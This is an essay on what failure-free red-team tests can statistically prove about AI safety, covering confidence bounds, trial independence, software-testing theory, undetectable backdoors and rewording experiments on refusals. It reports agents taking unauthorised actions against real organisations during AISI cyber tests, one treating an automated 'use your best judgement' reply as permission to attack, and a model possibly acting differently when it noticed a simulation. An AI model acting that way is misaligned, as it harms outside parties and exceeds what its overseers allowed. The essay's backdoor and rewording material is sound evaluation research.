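A tester usually knows the number of clean trials, *n*, and wants to learn the failure rate, *p*. The standard method is to reject every failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate not rejected satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so this rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

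After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The shortcut is inaccurate for very small tests. For five clean trials, it gives 60%, while the exact equation gives 45%. For a single clean trial, the exact bound is 95%.

These bounds have 95% confidence, meaning that a tester who uses the method repeatedly will set the bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular model's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below its bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew about the model beforehand.

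GPT-5.5 made no attacks in testing, but its true attack rate could still be above zero. Help Net Security does not give the number of runs, but the percentages for the other two models would fit 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If that guess is right and GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its true rate could be as high as 6%, about the rate measured for Sol.

Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that after a system has run for some number of hours without failing, an engineer with no other evidence can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same number again. A similar result holds for trials. If a tester starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then sees *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *n* are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or slightly over one half. An invoice agent that has completed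 300 jobs without failing would have about an even chance of completing the next 300 without failing. This starting assumption is too pessimistic for a system that engineers have good reasons to trust, but most of the confidence in such a system comes from those reasons and not from the test.

The same equations apply to a run of successes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a later model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. With 95% confidence, its success rate on that network is above 78%. Sol never succeeded, but if it also had 12 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker who can try a few dozen times would very likely break in at least once.

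### How far a clean result should move the odds

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio of a pass to measure how much more confident an evaluator should be afterward, which an upper bound does not show. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, APIsec Research Labs. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the paper assumes failure rates instead of measuring them, so its value lies in what the arithmetic implies for test design.

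Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or only 0.5%. After *n* harmless answers and no harmful ones, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is (0.995/0.99)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the model answers all of them harmlessly, the ratio is 13.7, so an evaluator who started with even odds should think the lower rate about 14 times as likely as the higher one. But if the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 answers give a ratio of only 1.3.

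Kaur calculates how many failure-free, independent trials an evaluator needs to meet several standards. Each of the three rows about odds compares the rate at the top of the column with half that rate.

| Standard | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the stated rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
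| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

When the behaviour is ten times rarer, the test must be ten times larger. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A clean result on that many independent prompts would meet every standard in the table at a rate of 1%, but at 0.1% it would meet only the first, the twofold shift. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. Even with that many trials, a clean result cannot double the odds if the rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic misuse is that rare, because the true rates are mostly unmeasured and in dispute.

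The shift the evaluator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Release then makes sense only if the odds of safety are at least 100 to 1. A regulator who starts from even odds needs the hundredfold shift in the bottom row, which means 915 clean trials at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

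These numbers are large partly because it is hard to tell a rate from half that rate. If the alternative is that the model never shows the behaviour, a tenfold shift in the odds against a 1% rate takes 230 clean trials instead of 458. Halving the requirement helps little with the rarest harms, where the number of trials falls short by a factor of a hundred or more.

### One failure against many clean trials

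Kaur shows that whether one observed failure outweighs a clean result depends on the failure rates being compared, though testers often assume it always does. When an evaluator compares a rate with half that rate, the two results carry equal weight at a rate of about 0.69/*n*. For a test of 520 prompts, that is 0.13%, or 1 in 750. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result below that rate and weaker evidence above it.

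At a rate of 0.1%, for example, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 1.3, while one failure among the 520 answers multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.5. As the behaviour gets rarer, the effect of a clean result on the odds shrinks to zero, but one failure still nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate.

The finding is less surprising than it sounds. At a rate of 1%, Kaur counts the clean result as 1.4 times as strong as a single failure, on a logarithmic scale. But a model should fail about five times in 520 prompts if its rate is 1%, and two or three times if its rate is 0.5%. One failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts, so it also favours the lower rate, by a factor of 6.8 compared with 13.7 for the clean result. If the lower rate is half the higher one, the two results favour opposite hypotheses while the clean one is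 stronger only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

One failure still refutes a claim that a model never does something. Kaur treats whether the model can produce a certain output at all as a separate question. If a red-team finding (a failure that people or programs provoked by attacking the model) would be a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by about 100. A clean result, however many prompts it covers, barely changes those odds if the behaviour is rare.

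### What counts as one trial

In all these formulas *n* is the number of independent trials, which evaluators can easily overstate. During AISI's cyber testing in 2026, some agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI had run a single challenge 122 times across several models, and it counted 19 such actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst could report that 8% of runs contained an unsanctioned action, or that there was about one action for every six runs. Neither number is the failure rate of any one model, because the runs pool several. And since all the runs used the same challenge, even a very precise rate for that challenge could be a poor guide to the next one.

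Kaur finds a similar ambiguity in the model card (the published description) of Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reports 4 failures on 328 held-out prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the failure rate is probably between 0.3% and 3.1%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of bad responses, so nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from it. In one of the four cases, about half of the model's responses were bad.

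Trials also lose independence when they resemble one another. Suppose the invoice agent always strays outside its folder on one type of job in ten and never on the others. A tester who gives it ten jobs of randomly chosen types will see ten clean runs 35% of the time. A tester who picks one job at random and runs it ten times will see ten clean runs 90% of the time, because the nine repeats add no information. Both testers could truthfully report ten clean runs, even though the agent's overall failure rate is 10%.

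Benchmarks usually fall between these extremes because they contain many prompts written from a smaller number of templates. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are. *ρ* is 0 when results within a family are unrelated, so every prompt counts, and 1 when they are always identical, so only the number of families counts. Even with *ρ* at only 0.1, 520 prompts in families of 25 are worth about 153 independent ones, which raises the upper bound after a clean result from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur warns that using this corrected number in the formulas is only a rough approximation, but clustering of this kind always makes a clean result more likely than the simple formula implies.

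The error is largest when a human attacker adapts. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages belong to a single line of attack. For a second trial, someone else must start over without seeing the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

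### One trial that shifts the odds ninefold

Evaluators need thousands of prompts only because each prompt hardly distinguishes a safe model from an unsafe one. A single trial of a more discriminating procedure can be strong evidence. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that exposes a flaw 90% of the time if the model has it and raises a false alarm 10% of the time if it does not. A model with the flaw passes with probability 0.1 and a model without it passes with probability 0.9, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model lacks the flaw by nine. An evaluator who began with even odds should now be 90% confident, and a pass in a second, independent campaign would raise the odds to 81 to 1. By comparison, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to favor a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% as strongly as the first campaign favors the absence of the flaw.

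This is the statistical form of a crucial experiment. The 90% probability that the test would have exposed the flaw corresponds to Deborah Mayo's requirement of severity. Duhem's second objection still applies, because the factor of nine compares a sound model only with one that has this particular flaw. A model with some other flaw might pass the campaign every time.

How far a pass shifts the odds depends much more on the detection rate than on the false-alarm rate. If the campaign never raised a false alarm, a pass would shift the odds tenfold rather than ninefold. If it instead detected the flaw 99% of the time, a pass would shift them ninetyfold. False alarms matter much more when the model fails, because a failure multiplies the odds of a flaw by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

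A high false-alarm rate can still make a pass weak evidence of safety. If an attack team gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models but also from 85% of acceptably safe ones, a pass raises the odds that a model is acceptably safe by a factor of only 1.5, and five independent passes together raise them less than one pass in the first example. For this reason, Kaur objects to reporting only an attack success rate. The numbers in both examples are illustrative, and Kaur does not attribute them to any published procedure.

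Evaluators measure the detection rate by running the procedure repeatedly on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the rate, and that without it nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

Evaluators also need to run enough trials on the control model. Suppose a procedure catches it in 9 of 10 independent trials. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61%, in which case a pass shifts the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9. Even ten detections out of ten show with 95% confidence only that the rate is above 74%. Showing that it is at least 90% takes 29 detections in a row. A single decisive trial of a new model may therefore depend on dozens of trials of an old one, though evaluators can reuse those for every later model.

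AISI's simulation can illustrate this too. A procedure of nine runs would have about a 95% chance of catching a model that attacks as often as Astra, but only a 44% chance of catching one that attacks as often as Sol. A positive control shows how well a test detects a flaw at least as pronounced as the control's, but the test may still miss a weaker version. Searching adaptively for failures, instead of repeating the same run, can raise the detection rate without adding as many trials.

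### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used the same formula to calculate how long it would take to test programs such as aircraft flight controls if the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With ten copies running side by side, the wait falls to 114,000 years, and even with 10,000 copies it is 114 years.

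Shortcuts did not help either. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, removing six bugs had reduced the probability of failure per input from 98% to below 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Testing ten inputs a second, they would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

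Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one in a million inputs and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could then calculate a tiny failure rate by multiplying rates large enough to measure. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't easily confirm independence either, because shared failures can be too rare to appear in a century of testing and still far too common for an aircraft.

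In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

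Failure-free tests can support more modest claims. Littlewood calculates that about 4,600 failure-free demands give 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in a thousand demands, and that 46,000 do the same for once in ten thousand. He cites a test of the second kind on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Experts had first judged this software using intensive tests that were not statistically representative of real operation, so the tests supported no direct claim about its failure rate. The experts combined them with other evidence and accepted a rate of one in a thousand instead of the one in ten thousand originally required. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that the weaker figure was enough.

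Littlewood also explains that the cautious course after a repair is to treat the program as new and restart the count from zero, because a fix can introduce a new fault and the earlier trials contain no information about it. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a fix might be further training or a new line in the system prompt. Even if the count restarts, repeated rounds of testing make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a developer tests a model like Astra five times, sees an attack, makes a change that has no effect and repeats the test. If the developer allows up to four rounds, the model will pass one of them 54% of the time. A reader who hears only about the last round will think the chance of such a pass was 18%.

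### Whether the test inputs resemble real ones

Running more independent trials lets an evaluator estimate a failure rate more precisely, but only for the kind of trial in the test. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers cannot calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. They can predict its failure rate in use only if they draw the test cases from that use.

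Kaur gives a short proof using a hypothetical model that fails on every input of one type and on no others. If that type is very rare in the test but makes up almost all real use, the test will probably show no failures, and the model will fail almost every time in real use. A test without failures therefore sets no limit on the failure rate in use unless the evaluator can also show how the test inputs are related to the inputs in real use.

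For public benchmarks, that relation looks weak. Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmarks are supposed to imitate attackers and most of the real questions came from ordinary users. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

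Agents are even more sensitive to the choice of trial. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about one for every 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73. In AISI's simulation, by contrast, Astra attacked between four and five times as often as Sol. The two tests counted different events under different conditions. In AISI's, for example, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI also cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. More runs of either test would make its percentage more precise, but would not show which percentage to expect when a company deploys the model.

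## When a finite set of tests covers every input

A series of trials without a failure never brings the upper bound on the failure rate to zero. In the 1970s, computer scientists asked whether a finite test could show that a program is correct on every input. Edsger Dijkstra claimed in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. But Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975) that a properly structured test can show their absence.

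Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem is about how a tester chooses inputs. A test is a set of inputs, and a program passes if it handles all of them correctly. A selection criterion is a rule for which sets count as a test, such as "the set must include a negative number". *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) restates the two properties that the theorem requires of a criterion. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes every test that satisfies it or fails every one. It is valid if, for any error in the program, at least one test that satisfies the criterion can reveal that error.

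To prove this, suppose the program gets some input wrong. Because the criterion is valid, the program fails at least one test that satisfies it. Because the criterion is also reliable, the program then fails every such test. So if the program passes even one of them, it gets every input right.

For example, a shop's program is meant to take 10% off invoices of 1,000 euros or more, and all amounts are whole euros. The programmer has written "more than 1,000" by mistake, so the program gives no discount on an invoice of exactly 1,000 but handles every other amount correctly.

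| Criterion for a test | Reliable for this program? | Valid for this program? |
|---|---|---|
| It contains only amounts below 1,000 | Yes, the program passes every such test | No, none of these tests can reveal the error |
| It contains an amount below 1,000 and an amount of 1,000 or more | No, the program passes with 500 and 2,000 but fails with 500 and 1,000 | Yes |
| It contains the amount 1,000 | Yes, the program fails every such test | Yes |

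A tester who always includes 1,000 will catch this error. The test with 500 and 2,000 misses it, even though it runs every line of the program and takes both branches, with and without the discount. Goodenough and Gerhart also gave examples in which running all of a program's statements or paths was not enough.

### Why the theorem is hard to use

Howden proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (1976) that no computable strategy can produce, for every program, a finite set of tests that reveals an error whenever the program has one. To see why, suppose a program should always return 0, but its code returns 1 if some other computation finishes within *n* steps, where *n* is the input. The program is correct only if the other computation never finishes. If a strategy could always produce a sufficient set of tests, we could run them to find out whether any given computation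 ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

A language model reads a limited length of text, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. Testing them all is possible in principle but not in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts that are only 20 fragments long.

*Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) showed that, under these definitions, every criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program, according to Zhu, Hall and May in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no test satisfying the criterion reveals. If that is the program's only error, as in the discount program, the program passes all those tests, and the criterion is reliable merely because it never finds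 the error. The same reasoning works for any number of errors if validity requires only that a faulty program fail some test.

Both properties also depend on the program. Suppose the programmer corrects the mistake at 1,000 but leaves in a line that gives the wrong total for 7,777. The criterion "contains 1,000" is no longer reliable, because the program passes with 1,000 alone and fails with 1,000 and 7,777 together. If the program has no errors, every criterion is reliable and valid, even one that allows an empty test. The tester therefore can't know in advance that a criterion has both properties without knowing something about which errors the program could contain.

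Weyuker and Ostrand proposed building tests from revealing subdomains, which are parts of the input range. In the simplest case, a subdomain is revealing if the program gets either all of its inputs right or all of them wrong, so testing any one input will expose an error if there is one. The discount program has three such subdomains: amounts below 1,000, exactly 1,000, and amounts above 1,000, provided that no line of code singles out 7,777.

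### One passed case that stands for its class

Bernot's *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, part of a line of work with Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre, makes this kind of knowledge an explicit part of the test. A test in this paper consists of a set of inputs, a judge and a list of hypotheses about the program. The hypotheses must be strong enough that, together with a pass, they imply that the program is correct.

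The most important of these is the uniformity hypothesis, which assumes that a program that is right on any one member of a class of inputs is right on all of them. A related one, the regularity hypothesis, assumes that a program that is right on all inputs up to a certain size is right on larger ones too. Bernot uses both to test a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. Regularity limits the tests to lists of up to three numbers, so there are at most four numbers to choose, including the new one. Four different numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, and under uniformity one example of each order is enough, so 24 tests cover infinitely many inputs.

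The more a tester assumes about a program, the fewer tests they need, ranging from every input if they assume almost nothing to none if they assume the program is correct. Bernot concedes that such hypotheses may seem unreasonable, and says that the goal of testing is to look for counterexamples, not to prove correctness. But testers who generalise from a few cases make such assumptions anyway, and writing them down lets others examine them.

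The judge's verdicts also depend on hypotheses. In one of Bernot's examples, a judge finds two stacks equal because they have the same height and contents. But the program also keeps a hidden counter, which differs between the stacks, and after one more item is added to each, the program reports the wrong top item for one of them.

In this framework, one passed test proves that a program is right on a whole range of inputs exactly when the tester has independent grounds for the hypothesis that, if the program is right on the chosen input, it is right on the rest. Without those grounds, the tester can't rule out a program that gets the chosen input right and some other input wrong. The test itself can't provide them, because such a program would also pass. The hypothesis need hold only for the input the tester chose. For example, an engineer who knows that heavier loads always strain a shelf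 more can test only the heaviest load.

Reading the code can provide such grounds. Suppose a tester has read the discount program and knows that it multiplies amounts at or above one fixed threshold by one fixed factor, but does not know either number. If the program returns 999 for an invoice of 999 and 900 for an invoice of 1,000, the factor must be 0.9, and the threshold must be above 999 and no higher than 1,000. These two tests prove that the program is correct for every whole amount, because a program with this structure cannot treat 7,777 differently from other amounts above the threshold.

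Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* applies the same approach to control structures, which decide what a program does next. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its response to an input depends only on its current state. If testers know the largest number of states the program can have, they can calculate a finite set of input sequences that would expose any deviation from the design. Some software around an AI model is simple enough to test this way, such as a rule that locks an agent out after three denied attempts to open a file.

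### Whether trained models justify the hypothesis

Testers cannot get the same grounds by reading a language model. Its code does largely the same multiplications for every prompt, so a single prompt can run nearly every line, and the differences in behaviour come from the learned numbers. GPT-4's uneven results on the Caesar cipher show that a hypothesis that would have been safe for a programmer's formula can fail for a language model.

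D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether a good score on one kind of input supports a prediction about another. They trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same data 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They compared the 50 models on ordinary test images and on stress tests made by heavily distorting the same images.

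| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied about 24 times as much. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the standard test. Arbitrary choices determine which of these models a developer gets.

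They found the same pattern in language. They trained BERT, an early language model, from five random starting points, then adapted each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on HANS, a stress test that detects when a model relies on shared words, and were almost unrelated to their standard scores (rank correlation 0.07). Scores on different stress tests were also mostly weakly related to one another, except for some pairs that tested the same weakness, so passing one stress test was poor evidence about the others.

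D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to its architecture or training method. A developer that repeats the training with a new seed would need to test again. These experiments are six years old, and BERT had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the differences may not be the same size in newer models. Later models still vary in another way, as Larsen's finding of unstable refusals shows.

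### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

The experiments with seeds don't rule out that a large enough test would distinguish a good model from a bad one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a test can fail if someone dishonest trained the model. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly.

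One construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount. If it finds one, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the unaltered classifier. An auditor who doesn't have the key and can only submit applications and read the answers can't feasibly find an input on which the two classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature.

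The proof assumes that forging signatures is computationally infeasible, the same assumption that signatures rely on elsewhere. The auditor would get the same answers whether the claim "no small change to an application can flip the decision" was true or false, however cleverly they chose the inputs. Tests can support a claim about errors on ordinary applications much better, because a valid signature would almost never occur in one by chance.

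Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor who can read the entire model and its training data. These results rest on other assumptions about hard mathematical problems and cover only certain simple training methods, such as one for networks with a single hidden layer. They do not show that developers can hide such a backdoor from someone who inspects a modern language model, or that any existing model contains one. However, Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, a defender with full access to the model and enough labelled examples of the trigger can reconstruct the rule that sets it off.

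Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to verify the training itself, including the source of its random numbers. This would replace the missing hypothesis about the model with evidence about how the developer made it. They note that this verification is much harder when the client also relies on the developer's expertise to design the training.

### Guarantees for a region around one input

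In some cases, a tester can prove that the result for one input also holds for similar inputs. Cohen and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose a filter labels images as violent or harmless. The smoothed filter makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, labels them all and returns the most common label. If two images are similar, their noisy copies overlap heavily, so the share of copies given each label cannot differ much between them.

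If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label gets at least a share *p* of the votes, where *p* is more than half, no change smaller than *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2 when *p* is 97.7%. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

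Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "harmless". By the rule of three, the true share of noisy copies that get this label is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. The guaranteed distance is then 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. The 1,000 samples therefore cover the infinitely many images within that distance, and the uniformity hypothesis follows from the mathematics of the noise.

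The region is small, though. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and a change of 1.37 spread evenly over all of them shifts each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed filter. It shows only that the label stays the same, so if the filter wrongly labels a violent image harmless, the method can certify that mistake for the whole region.

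Smoothing can neutralise a planted backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that this requires the defender to know a limit on how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Randomized smoothing can also use noise suited to data other than images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee and applies it to attackers who change labels in the training data. For prompts, a tester could randomly delete or replace words and certify the result against a limited number of word changes. But the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while changing almost every word. A guarantee for every request with the same meaning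 would need a mathematical definition of when two requests mean the same thing, which nobody has for ordinary language.

### Covering pairs and triples of conditions

Software testers with many settings to check often assume that a failure depends on only a few of them. Suppose the invoice agent's tester lists ten conditions that can each be off or on, such as a long job, a Portuguese system prompt, a missing file or an error message. These have 1,024 combinations. If every failure depends on at most two conditions, the tester only needs to test each pair in all four versions: both off, both on, and each on without the other. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, so there are 180 versions to cover.

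Six runs are enough to test every pair of the ten conditions in all four on/off combinations. In the first run, the tester leaves all ten conditions off. Across the other five, the tester turns on each condition in a different set of three runs. This is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three runs from five. Any two conditions are both off in the first run. They are both on in at least one other run, because two sets of three runs out of five must overlap. Since the sets differ, each condition is also on at least once without the other.

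This test can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Ten conditions form 120 triples, each with eight possible settings, or 960 in all. A single run covers 120 of these, so six runs cover at most 720. Covering all 960 takes twelve runs, still far fewer than the 1,024 needed to test every combination of the ten conditions.

These numbers assume that the agent always fails when the right conditions occur together. A language model may fail only some of the time, so the tester has to repeat each combination. If a pair of conditions makes the agent fail as often as GPT-6 Astra attacked in AISI's simulation, nine runs of each combination, or 54 in all, are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

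The method also cannot cover a condition that nobody listed, and it treats each setting as uniform, so one run with a Portuguese system prompt has to stand for all Portuguese system prompts. For language models, uniformity is probably the weaker assumption, because requests can vary in more ways than a list of settings can capture. Combinatorial coverage therefore suits an agent's tools, permissions and safeguards better than the text it reads.

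### Testing relations between outputs

Often nobody knows the correct output for an input, but it is still clear how two outputs should relate. A model that approves a loan for someone who earns 50,000 should also approve it if the same person earns 55,000. NOMOS, a testing framework from 2023, lets users write down such relations and then generates thousands of inputs to look for violations. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents its successor, LaZ.

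Some relations allow for chance. In a simulated moon landing, a greater starting height gives the spacecraft more time and should make landing easier. NOMOS plays ten games from the original height and ten from the greater one, and reports a violation if the spacecraft lands less often from the greater height. LaZ stops as soon as the remaining games can't change the verdict. If the spacecraft has landed six times from the original height and twice from the greater one, with three games left from the greater height, it can land at most five times from there, so the relation has already failed. Isychev and colleagues report that LaZ found as many bugs as NOMOS with a median of 33% more tests per second. They used 32 specifications for models that handle tables, images, speech commands, hotel reviews and simulated control tasks, and didn't test any chatbots.

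A tester could require a language model to treat two requests the same way if they have the same meaning but different wording. This checks the uniformity hypothesis directly, and a violation shows that testing one wording cannot replace testing the other. Experiments have found many such violations. If no violation appears, the tester has learned only about the pairs tried, because NOMOS and LaZ search for counterexamples and do not prove that a relation always holds.

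Even a relation that always holds may be weak evidence of safety. A model that answers every harmful request does so however the request is worded, and a loan model that rejects everyone never violates the salary rule. Relation tests therefore need at least some cases where a judge can tell whether the output is acceptable.

Chance also causes more trouble here than in ordinary tests. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time with either of two wordings, and a tester samples ten answers to each. The second wording will get fewer refusals than the first in about 41% of such comparisons, even though the wording makes no difference. A tester who counts every shortfall as a violation would report many false violations. So for language models the relation has to concern failure rates, and the tester needs enough samples of each wording to estimate them.

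## Experiments that vary wording, sampling, set-up and scoring

If a model refuses a harmful request and then answers a reworded version, the new wording may have caused the change. But the model might also have answered if the tester had repeated the original, since the small models in Larsen's study gave varying verdicts on up to 28% of requests. The tester can check this by repeating the original wording several times and counting how often the verdict changes. This gives the noise floor, the amount of variation that appears when the tester changes nothing. Only variation above the noise floor is evidence that wording matters, and the same check works for any other condition.

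### Wording

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from the HarmBench and AdvBench test sets and put each into five surface forms, which are different ways of writing the same request. The forms were the original English, a paraphrase made by machine-translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Some earlier studies had the tested model reword the requests, which mixes up its skill at rewording with its safety. Zhou and colleagues instead prepared all the forms beforehand and sent the same 1,850 prompts to five models at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the five, judged whether each answer contained useful harmful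 content.

Average rates of unsafe answers differed little between wordings. Across the five models, the rate was 12% for the original wording and 8% to 13% for the four new forms. Each new form was compared with the original on each model, and only six of these 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for multiple tests. In five of those six, the new form produced fewer unsafe answers. Indirect questions, for example, cut DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 6.8%. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, from 7.6% to 13.5%. The comparisons could have missed smaller effects, but they do not support the idea that one kind of rewording is dangerous for every model.

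The forms differed much more in which requests failed. The table gives each result as a share of all 370 requests.

| Model | Unsafe in the original wording | Unsafe in the worst single form | Unsafe in at least one of five forms | Safe in the original, unsafe in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
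| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

The fourth column shows the requests that failed in at least one form. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other four forms exposed failures on 48 of the 315 requests (15%) that had passed in the original wording, even though the original wording had the highest failure rate of the five. A tester who looked only at average failure rates would wrongly think the original test had covered the worst case.

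To measure the noise floor, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 changed its words in 98% of the repeats, but neither model's verdict changed on any of the 370 requests. The true floor for these two models is therefore probably below 1%, far less than the 9.2% and 6.2% that became unsafe under another form. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the floor for the other three models, so chance might account for some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13% gap, the largest of any model.

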